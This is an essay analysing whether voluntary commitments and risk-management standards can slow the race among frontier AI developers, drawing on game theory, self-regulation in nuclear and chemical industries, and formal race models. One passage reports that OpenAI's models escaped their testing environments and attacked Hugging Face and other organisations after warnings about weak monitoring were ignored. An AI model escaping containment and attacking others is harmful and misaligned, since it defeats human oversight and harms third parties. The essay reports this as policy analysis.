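# Voluntary commitments and risk-management standards as ways to slow the AI race

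## Why AI companies race, and what could make them wait

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI build competing models. Each company sells more and raises money more easily when its model is the best available. Each also has to decide how long to test a new model, how much to spend on securing it, and whether to hold it back if the tests turn up something dangerous. Those precautions take time, which rivals can use to get ahead. "Race dynamics" is the usual term for each developer moving faster, or more carelessly, than it would without competition.

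Since 2023, governments and companies have tried to ease the pressure to race, at first largely through public promises and published procedures for managing risk. It is disputed whether these can slow a company while its rivals keep going, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of race the companies are in.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, described how competition can lead AI companies to neglect safety. If one company cuts its safety spending to develop faster, its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' places worsen, so they have a reason to cut too. Once all of them have cut, their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but their systems are riskier. This "race to the bottom" requires a real advantage in being first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield acknowledge that the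 advantage may be weak, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and enter a market that is better understood.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they generally don't cut back on safety to get there first. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers penalize drug companies for unsafe products. They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster could cause more damage than the company could pay for.

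AI companies are in two races. One is to release products, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a few companies competing in it "to win market share and attract investor cash". The other is to train stronger models, whether or not anyone outside the company ever uses them. This second race has become more important as models have begun to help build their successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly for this reason. A company that leads in training can therefore use its models to extend its lead. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic tells investors in its filing for a share sale that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research.

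A requirement to test models before launch slows the race to release them, but it may not slow the race to train them, because a company can use an unreleased model to help develop the next one.

### Reported pressure on safety work

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, the company's flagship of 2023, but only days with the newer and stronger o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Sources told the newspaper that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. The report drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester as saying, "This is when we should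 be more cautious, not less". Short tests can miss dangers that are slow to appear. Testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months in, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*.

OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is a partial answer, since fewer days need not mean less testing. But OpenAI had earlier committed to having specialists give models extra training to see whether someone could turn them to uses such as making biological weapons, and the Financial Times found that it had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's automation also didn't help METR, an outside organisation that evaluates models. METR wrote that it had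 examined o3 "in a relatively short time" and with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have drawn out higher performance. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that complaint.

The New York Times reported a more serious case on 29 September 2026. Two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations. According to the summary in The Straits Times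 (2026), which ran the article under the same title, OpenAI responded that it was committed to safety and to acting promptly on the problems people report.

The emails are good evidence that a release date outweighed a safety concern. They are weaker evidence that rivalry drove the deadline, since companies set deadlines for many reasons. They also can't show that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. Bad management at one company probably doesn't fully explain what happened. Amodei, admittedly a competitor, writes that similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

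A few days after the Times report, David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, wrote in The Atlantic about why he had resigned. He blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule, and said that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This is one insider's judgement, and all three cases concern OpenAI, but in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier developers described every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

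### A two-company example

An example with invented numbers shows why well-meaning companies might still rush. Companies A and B have each built a new model. Each can wait until it finishes its safety tests, or rush the model out. The numbers below measure how good each result is for each company, counting money, reputation and its wish not to cause harm, with A's number first.

| | B waits | B rushes |
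|---|---|---|
| A waits | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A rushes | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B waits, A gets 8 by rushing and 6 by waiting. If B rushes, A gets 3 by rushing and 1 by waiting. Rushing is better by 2 in both cases, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. Game theorists say that rushing *dominates* waiting. B is in the same position, so in this game, called the prisoner's dilemma, both rush and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each by waiting.

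A promise doesn't help in this game. If B promises to wait and A believes it completely, A's best reply is to rush and collect 8.

A penalty can make both companies wait if the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, is large enough. A fine of 10 with a one-in-four chance of detection gives an expected penalty of 2.5. Rushing then brings 5.5 against a rival that waits, less than the 6 from waiting, and 0.5 against a rival that rushes, less than the 1 from waiting. Waiting is now the better choice whatever the rival does, as it would be with any expected penalty above 2. Both companies therefore wait, and neither pays the fine. But if the chance of detection falls to one in ten, the expected penalty is only 1, and both companies rush as before. The penalty doesn't have to come from a government. Lawsuits or lost customers have the same effect if rushing reliably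 leads to them.

Suppose there is also a third company that the scheme does not cover, perhaps in another country. It takes some of A and B's business while they finish their tests, so each gets only 4 instead of 6 when both wait. The other numbers stay the same. A company that rushes while the other waits now gains 4, because it gets 8 instead of 4, so the expected penalty must be above 4 before both will reliably wait. With the old penalty of 2.5, one company rushes and the other does best by waiting.

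That conclusion depends on the assumption that the outsider hurts companies that wait but not a company that rushes. If the outsider also took 2 from a company that rushed alone, leaving it 6 instead of 8, a penalty just above 2 would still be enough. So a company that cites an outside rival as its reason to hurry should give some evidence that hurrying would protect it from that rival.

The incentives change if rushing alone brings 5 instead of the 8 in the original table, perhaps because customers distrust a hastily tested product. A now does better by waiting if B waits (6 against 5), but still does better by rushing if B rushes (3 against 1). The game therefore has two stable outcomes, both waiting and both rushing, in which neither company can gain by changing course alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt.

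Here a promise can work without any penalty, provided the other side believes it. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B waiting. Waiting is then worth 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A on average, and rushing is worth 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so A does better by waiting when *p* is above two thirds. If A thinks B is 50 per cent likely to wait, A rushes. If a credible promise raises that to 80 per cent, A waits. The same reasoning applies to B. The outside rival can undo this too, by again cutting the value of both waiting to 4. That is less than the 5 a company gets by rushing alone, so the game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma, in which promises have no effect.

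Whether AI companies would wait depends heavily on which game they are playing. Askell and colleagues point out that a real race unfolds over many rounds. A company that cheats can expect its rivals to retaliate later, which makes cheating less attractive and can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt. They add that if progress is very fast, one round may settle the race, so the threat of retaliation deters less.

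This suggests that promises are more likely to work in the race to release products than in the race to train models. Companies release products repeatedly and publicly. If a training lead compounds because the stronger model speeds up work on the next, the race looks more like a single decisive round. This is an inference from a very simple model. Real companies can wait a little or a lot, and often nobody can tell whether a rival has kept its word. Formal models of the AI race examine these complications further.

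### Four tools and four questions

Four kinds of tool might change the numbers in the table or the companies' beliefs about each other. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make. One example is the one-page White House accord of September 2026, which President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A risk-management standard is a published procedure for finding, assessing, treating and recording risks, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. A binding rule is a legal duty, such as those in the European Union's AI Act. A company that breaks one can face a fine, an order or liability. In an agreement between states, each government restrains its own developers on condition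 that the others do the same.

The example yields four questions to put to each of them.

1. *Does the tool change what a company loses by waiting?* In the prisoner's dilemma waiting costs 2 whatever the rival does, and a tool that leaves this cost in place leaves the outcome in place. In an assurance game it may be enough to change what each company expects of the other.

2. *Does it hold when it becomes costly?* The reward for rushing can grow. If launching alone came to be worth 12 instead of 8, the expected penalty would have to exceed 6. Promises face the same strain. In 2018 OpenAI pledged to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-minded project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. That cost little while no such project was near.

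3. *Can outsiders see a breach?* A fine that follows one breach in ten has to be ten times as large as one that follows every breach. Visibility matters for promises too, because rivals who can't check a promise have less reason to believe it. The public learned of the shortened tests of 2025 and the unheeded warnings of 2026 because insiders talked to journalists, in the second case months after the emails.

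4. *Does it cover the rivals that matter?* A single company outside the scheme was enough to double the necessary penalty in the example, and to make a believed promise worthless. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House accord, and all six are American.

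## What self-regulation achieved in nuclear power, chemicals and environmental management

Older industries tried promises and standards long before AI companies did, so researchers have had time to study the results. The main difficulty in judging these programmes is that companies choose whether to join. If clean companies sign up, the members will look good even if the programme does nothing, while a useful programme can look useless if dirty companies join to deflect criticism. Much of the disagreement in this research is about how to correct for that choice.

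### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident cost electric utilities across the country market value, and American regulators had not approved another new plant by 2008, according to Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*. The utilities responded that year by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first chairman explained that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

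INPO sent teams to inspect members' plants and rated what they found. Executives at other utilities saw the ratings, so a badly run plant embarrassed its owner in front of the people whose business it endangered. The ratings also affected what a utility paid for insurance. INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, quotes the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to the paper, INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and the NRC then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

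The case for INPO's success rests largely on Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on well over one hundred interviews. The book describes in detail how safety practices changed, but it can't show what would have happened without INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that in concentrated industries almost every firm tends to join such a programme at the same time, which leaves no outsiders to compare the members with. The NRC also supervised the same plants throughout, so INPO's contribution is hard to separate from the regulator's.

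INPO also benefited from dealing with a small number of companies and from government regulation that had already reduced competition between them. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs lost money, but it generally didn't lose customers to a less careful rival.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry had a similar motive but a much weaker programme. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and the industry's own polls showed that most of the public didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the leading American trade body, made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership.

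As King and Lenox describe it, the programme had six codes with over 100 management practices, but no targets for results. The pollution code required members to keep reducing waste but didn't specify an amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed themselves every year, and the chief executive signed the form. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had not done so by 2000. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust rules were part of the reason, since they often limit how far competitors can punish one another.

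King and Lenox tested whether members of the chemical industry's voluntary programme cut their toxic releases faster than non-members. They used the reports that American factories must file on their releases of toxic chemicals, covering 3,606 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted releases by toxicity and compared each facility with what its size and line of business would predict. In their simpler model, members improved more slowly than non-members, but that model can't rule out hidden differences between the two groups. Members may, for instance, have reported their early emissions more fully and so looked dirtier at the start. When King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant. This second test is fairer but weaker, because it relies only on the few companies that joined or left after the programme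 began. Neither test found evidence that members improved faster.

After 1990, members of Responsible Care kept improving at about their old rate, while non-members improved faster than before. The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so without this comparison the program would have looked like a great success.

The companies that joined were more often large, well known and heavily polluting for their line of business. King and Lenox suggest that a common code can act as a "smoke screen" for such companies. Without one, each company would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. With a common code, a company can join to improve its reputation, change very little, and still point to its membership after an accident.

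Gamper-Rabindran and Finger were not satisfied with either of the earlier tests, so they looked for something that would push a company into the programme without directly affecting pollution at the plant they were measuring. They relied mainly on the company's other plants. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care takes Dow less extra work. If Dow then joins, its Louisiana plant enters the programme too, although the pressure in New Jersey has not directly changed that plant's pollution. If plants that enter this way become cleaner than similar plants outside the programme, the programme is probably the reason.

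Membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9 per cent, according to the final estimates, which cover 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Pollution across the sample fell by about 4 per cent a year over the same period. An earlier draft found increases of 7 to 9 per cent in some versions of the analysis and no clear change in others, so the exact figure is uncertain. The method also assumes that cleaner technology doesn't spread from one plant to another. If it did, the programme would look better than it was, so this weakness can't explain the estimated increase.

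The same two researchers reached a very different conclusion about accidents. Their paper *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a cut of 69 per cent. Matching members with similar non-members gave a much smaller estimate of 0.66, which is still a real gain.

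One plausible reason that a programme with no penalties reduced accidents but not pollution is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. A company that wants fewer explosions can use its peers' advice without being forced to. Even this gain may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found no significant reduction in accidents among members between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that either the benefit was limited to the early years or the rest of the industry caught up.

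### When outside auditors arrived

Critics had long complained that nobody independent checked the members. In 1992 a campaign organisation, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 Responsible Care facilities with nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but these were not audits. When the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to give the required information.

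From 2005 the association required every member to obtain certification from an independent auditor and renew it every three years. This seems to have made little difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Both teams compared members with non-members before and after the change, and checked whether companies' choice to join could explain the result. They could have missed a small effect. But the auditors certified management practices, and a company can have the right procedures in place without reducing its emissions.

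Members still benefited from the programme. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to others in the industry after Bhopal, but that this harm shrank once Responsible Care existed. Regulators also seem to have gone easier on members. Li and Khanna (2018) found in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* that members received fewer planned inspections from the federal workplace-safety agency, and possibly more lenient ones. This is probably the most worrying part of the chemical industry's experience for anyone hoping that promises will restrain AI companies, because a voluntary programme can relieve outside pressure on companies without changing much of what they do.

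### ISO 14001 and the law behind it

Outside auditing has a better record with ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996. It is an older relative of the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001. To be certified, a facility must review its environmental practices, make a plan, assign responsibility for it and have a way of correcting problems, but it doesn't have to show that it pollutes less or breaks fewer rules. Setting up the system and paying for the first audit cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility, and certified facilities face a new audit every year.

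Even so, Potoski and Prakash concluded in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) that certified facilities obeyed the law better than they would have without certification. They examined 3,709 American facilities subject to air-pollution rules, of which 151 were certified by the end of 2001, and measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each one spent in violation. Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4 per cent of the time and the others 12.5 per cent, a raw difference of only about four days a year. Yet Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification reduced a facility's time in violation by about 25 days a year.

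Most of that estimate therefore comes from their correction for which facilities joined. They first modelled which facilities would seek a certificate, and found that those with middling compliance records and frequent inspections were more likely to do so than those with spotless records. They then used that model to estimate how the certified facilities would have behaved without the standard. Several other statistical models also linked certification to better compliance, which supports the result, but a reader who distrusts the correction has only the four days as evidence. In their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski report that members also pollute less on average.

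Potoski and Prakash think the outside audits discouraged companies from shirking. The disappointing results of certification in Responsible Care suggest that audits alone are not enough. The law may explain why ISO 14001 did better. The standard helped facilities comply with rules that government inspectors were already enforcing, and a violation found by an auditor could lead to a penalty. Potoski and Prakash don't claim that the standard would work if those rules were weaker.

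Other research on American environmental enforcement supports this reading. Facilities were more likely to report their own violations if inspectors had recently visited or prosecutors had brought a case against them. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short) found that, among facilities that had committed to policing themselves, those with clean records went on to have fewer abnormal toxic releases, but it found no such improvement at those with worse records. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep their commitments to self-regulate. It concluded that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

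### Do AI companies meet the conditions?

Andrew King, one of the two researchers who first tested Responsible Care, later listed what effective programmes have in common in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*: pressure from campaigners or a threat of government regulation; impartial evaluation, often by third parties; and a forum for changing the rules. INPO's example adds another condition, a shared reputation strong enough to make companies care about their rivals' mistakes. Members also need to have something to lose if the others turn against them.

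Frontier developers, like nuclear utilities, are few in number, which helps self-regulation. They may also share a reputation, since outsiders who can't tell companies apart tend to blame all of them. Barnett and King cite a study in which one company's drug recall lowered the share prices of 50 rivals by 1 per cent. In the car industry, a recall by Ford or Chrysler cost General Motors more than it cost the company that made the faulty cars. It would take similar work on AI to find out whether the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models hurt OpenAI's competitors or sent them new customers. If it sent them customers, the companies have much less reason to police one another.

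Inspection of AI models has been much weaker than inspection of nuclear plants. METR's hurried evaluation of o3 is one example. AI inspectors probably also have a harder job, because an INPO team could see a fault in a plant that was already running, while an AI inspector has to judge what a model might do later with unknown users.

The power to exclude a company has little effect on its own. A company expelled from Responsible Care would have lost its place in a trade association, whereas a low INPO rating cost a utility money and could draw scrutiny from the NRC. Removing a company from the White House accord would embarrass it but wouldn't stop it from training and selling models. Exclusion would matter more if insurers, large customers or governments refused to deal with companies outside the scheme.

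The remaining condition is a regulator that can impose penalties, and it is at least partly met in Europe, where authorities can fine AI companies under the AI Act. But the NRC was so useful to INPO because it could quickly stop a plant from operating, at great expense to the owner. An expected penalty of that sort makes waiting worthwhile in the two-company example. A fine that arrives long after a launch is a weaker threat, particularly if the profits from launching first already cover it.

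### What changes when there is a race

None of these industries was racing to be first. Chemical companies competed, but one that spent an extra year cutting its emissions didn't risk falling permanently behind. A manager could budget for an ISO 14001 certificate, but a frontier AI developer that gives up part of its lead may not know in advance how much it will lose.

This makes the successes less likely than the failures to carry over to AI. INPO appears to have worked, but among companies that had little to gain from overtaking each other. Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution when companies were tempted to cheat only to save money, and there's little reason to expect a similar programme to do better when the temptation is larger. The accident results offer some hope, because a developer that believes a dangerous model would damage its own business has a reason to be careful without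 being forced. But that reason weakens if the developer thinks a rival will build the model anyway.

These programmes asked companies to run plants more safely or more cleanly, not to build fewer plants or build them later. A company could follow every Responsible Care code and still expand as fast as it liked. The evidence is therefore fairly informative about whether AI companies will carry out the tests and keep the records they have promised, but much less so about whether a promise could make them slow down.

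Self-regulation can also develop too slowly to keep up with AI companies. Responsible Care ran for about 16 years before outside certification became compulsory, and researchers then needed several more years of data to see that certification had changed little. By comparison, OpenAI cut its testing time in about two years, between GPT-4 and o3.

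## Models of the AI race and of binding promises, 2013–2026

Researchers have used simple mathematical models to try to learn how a race changes a company's willingness to be careful, which the record of older industries can't show. The models' conclusions depend heavily on a few assumptions, especially about who suffers from a disaster and whether rivals can respond to one another.

### A race that a careless team can win

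*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* (its skill at building AI) and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

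Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.5, while team B has a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.1. A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.5, so B wins despite being less capable. The chance of disaster is then 90 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if A had won.

This draw shows how the scoring works, but teams in the model wouldn't choose those safety levels. They settle into an equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level. In every equilibrium that Armstrong and colleagues found, the most capable team wins, but it has to give up some of its precautions to stay ahead.

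How much it gives up depends on a parameter called enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so it doesn't mind who wins when enmity is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own, and each capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. The change also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster if the team wins. Each of *n* equally placed teams wins one time in *n*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and if that exceeds 1, the teams take full precautions. If *µ* and *e*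 are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams each choose 0.2.

If everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level based on its lead over the runner-up, *Δ*. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up would have to cut its own level to just below *s* − *Δ*. Its expected payoff would then be roughly *s* − *Δ*, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win, where *e* is the level of enmity. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. In the example, A leads by 0.2 and enmity is 1, so A's highest such level is only 0.2.

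The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster when *µ* is 1. Enmity is 1 except in the last column.

| What teams know | A and B in the example | Average, two teams | Average, five teams | Average, two teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only their own | 60% | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 80% | 67% | 83% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. With enmity at 0.5 and *µ* at 5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

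In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the race is always safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take more risks. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know every team's capability or only their own depends on the enmity between them and on how much skill matters. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust and merging teams, and in some circumstances keeping capabilities secret.

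The case for secrecy assumes that teams choose their safety level once, without being able to react to each other. The whole model also assumes a single winner. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) objects that existing models focus largely on such winner-takes-all races, although several advanced AI systems may coexist. It also points to the Windfall Clause, a proposal for companies to share extraordinary AI profits widely. This would presumably lower what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, because losing the race would be less bad for a team.

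Armstrong and colleagues also mention agreements between teams, but they don't model what would stop a team from breaking one. Their arithmetic suggests that teams would need something to stop them. If two uninformed teams with *µ* and *e* at 1 agreed to take full precautions, either team could cut its precautions slightly and gain twice as much as it lost.

### When safety rules help and when they get in the way

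*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that lasts many rounds. In each round a team is either safe, which costs money, or unsafe, which lets it move faster. Teams earn a little each round, and the first to reach the goal wins a large prize, which teams share if they tie. An unsafe team risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

In this evolutionary model, each team tends to copy others in the population that are earning more, and occasionally switches behaviour at random. Teams don't calculate what their rivals will do. Researchers use the model to work out which behaviour prevails in the long run.

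A follow-up paper by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, used a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 rounds and an unsafe team that moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. Two safe teams split the prize, which gives each 50 a round. Each also earns 2 a round and pays 1 for safety, for a total of 51 a round. When an unsafe team races a safe one, the unsafe team takes the whole prize in less time and averages 152.4 a round, multiplied by its chance of avoiding disaster, while the safe team gets 0.6 a round. Two unsafe teams average 77 a round each, multiplied by the same chance.

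| Chance of disaster | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Behaviour that prevails | Better for the teams as a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 121.9 | 61.6 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 50% | 51 | 76.2 | 38.5 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 70% | 51 | 45.7 | 23.1 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 90% | 51 | 15.2 | 7.7 | Safe | Safe |

When the prize is much larger than the income from each round, safety is better for the group if the chance of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/*v*, where *v* is the speed of an unsafe team relative to a safe one. That threshold is 33 per cent here. Teams become safe without outside pressure only if the chance exceeds 1 − 1/(3*v*), or 78 per cent. Rules against unsafe development therefore help when the chance of disaster is between 33 and 78 per cent, and are unnecessary above that range. Below it, Han and colleagues argue, the rules suppress risk-taking that leaves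 the teams better off, which they call over-regulation. A regulator would also struggle to know which range it was in, because the risks of a new technology often become clear only once people are using it.

The over-regulation result depends on counting only the racing teams' gains and losses. At a 20 per cent risk, two unsafe teams each earn 10.6 more than two safe ones. That advantage would disappear if every disaster also caused outsiders a loss of more than 53, which is about what one safe team earns. A serious AI disaster could easily harm the public far more than that, and the range in which rules do harm could then shrink to almost nothing. The supporting material for *To regulate or not* considers disasters as a collective risk, but the boundaries above assume that only the careless team bears the loss. They also apply only to short races, where the final prize outweighs what teams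 earn on the way.

Besides limiting innovation, rules can reduce investment in safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it. A weak minimum standard can lead the first company to invest less in safety than it would with no rule, so that the final product only just complies. In other cases, a minimum standard makes the product safer and leaves both companies better off, because it holds them to a commitment they couldn't make separately.

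In the row for a 70 per cent risk, a team that is sure its rival will be safe does better by being safe too, with a payoff of 51 rather than 45.7. Unsafe behaviour still prevails, because a safe team does so badly against an unsafe rival. This is an assurance game like the one in the two-company example, and a promise that rivals believed could be enough to make both teams safe. With these numbers, though, such games arise only when the risk is between about 67 and 78 per cent. From 33 to 67 per cent, a team does better by being unsafe even if it is sure its rival will be safe.

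### Pledges that carry a penalty

The 2021 paper proposes a way to make pledges work across the whole middle range without punishing everyone. Before a race, any two teams can agree to be safe in every round, but the agreement holds only if both accept it. Joining can slightly reduce a team's payoff. A team that joins and then breaks the agreement is punished by losing speed, while a team that stays out is not punished for being unsafe.

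Han and colleagues modelled punishment by either the partner that kept its word or an outside institution, such as the European Union or the United Nations. In their main example, punishment cuts the violator's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a safe team. A partner that punishes also slows down, from 1 to 0.7 if punishment is efficient. If it is inefficient, the partner loses as much speed as the violator and stops. An institution can punish without slowing the honest team, but Han and colleagues leave the institution's own costs to later research.

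The population can contain five kinds of team:

- honest racers, which never pledge and are always unsafe
- cheats, which pledge and are unsafe anyway
- teams that never pledge but are always safe
- teams that keep their pledges but leave punishment to others
- teams that keep their pledges and punish partners that don't.

The last two kinds are safe only with a partner that has also pledged. Against anyone else they race.

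When the risk of disaster is low, honest racers take over, so the pledges don't suppress the risk-taking that benefits the group. In the lower part of the middle range, pledgers that punish take over. At higher risks, most teams are safe without pledging. Punishing all unsafe behaviour works less well. Where punishment is effective and burdens the punisher little, it makes teams too cautious at low risk, and where punishment is inefficient, much of the middle range stays unsafe. Punishment by institutions produces similar results to punishment by partners, although a penalty half as large works less well in the middle range.

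These results do not support promises without penalties. The pledges are voluntary only in that a team can refuse to make one. At a 50 per cent risk, a team that breaks an unpunished pledge gets an average payoff of 76.2 instead of 51, while its honest partner gets 0.6, so a team that intends to cheat has good reason to sign. Even with penalties, some cheats survived when punishment was inefficient, and Han and colleagues conclude that participants need "an effective mechanism to punish commitment violators".

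In the model, a partner notices unsafe behaviour and slows the offender down. It's not obvious how AI companies would do this, since Google, for example, has no direct way to slow OpenAI. Han and colleagues suggest damage to the violator's reputation, or legal contracts. Competition law limits what rivals may agree to, but a contract with heavy damages would at least resemble the penalty in the model.

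The model also has teams interact in pairs, so a team can be safe with one partner and race against another. A company with a single leading AI model can't both test it carefully to keep a pledge to one rival and rush the testing to beat another, so one strong outsider might set all the pledgers racing again. Han and colleagues expect larger groups to give similar results, but they left group pledges for future work.

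### What makes companies cooperate

Askell and colleagues approached the problem from the other direction in 2019. They asked what would make a company willing to be careful, and identified five conditions:

- *High trust*: it expects its rivals to be careful too.
- *Shared upside*: it gains a lot if everyone is careful.
- *Low exposure*: it loses little if it is careful and a rival isn't.
- *Low advantage*: it gains little by cutting corners while others are careful.
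- *Shared downside*: it suffers badly if everyone cuts corners.

These conditions help explain what the different tools do. Fines and lawsuits reduce the advantage of cutting corners. Customers who pay more for safe products increase the shared upside and reduce exposure. The penalties in the 2021 model mainly reduce advantage, and without them, trust alone achieves nothing in most of the middle range.

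Trust also tends to reinforce itself, because a company that visibly trusts a rival gives the rival a reason to trust it in return. Distrust spreads in the same way. Close competition makes cooperation harder, because a company nearly level with its rival has more to gain from a small betrayal. Askell and colleagues proposed correcting mistaken beliefs about rivals, working together on shared research problems, opening development to more oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards.

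Their analysis assumes that being first brings an advantage. It also assumes that companies seek only profit, which they regard as a worst case. It gives the direction of each condition's effect, but not the size. They also admit that a company can neglect safety without deciding to.

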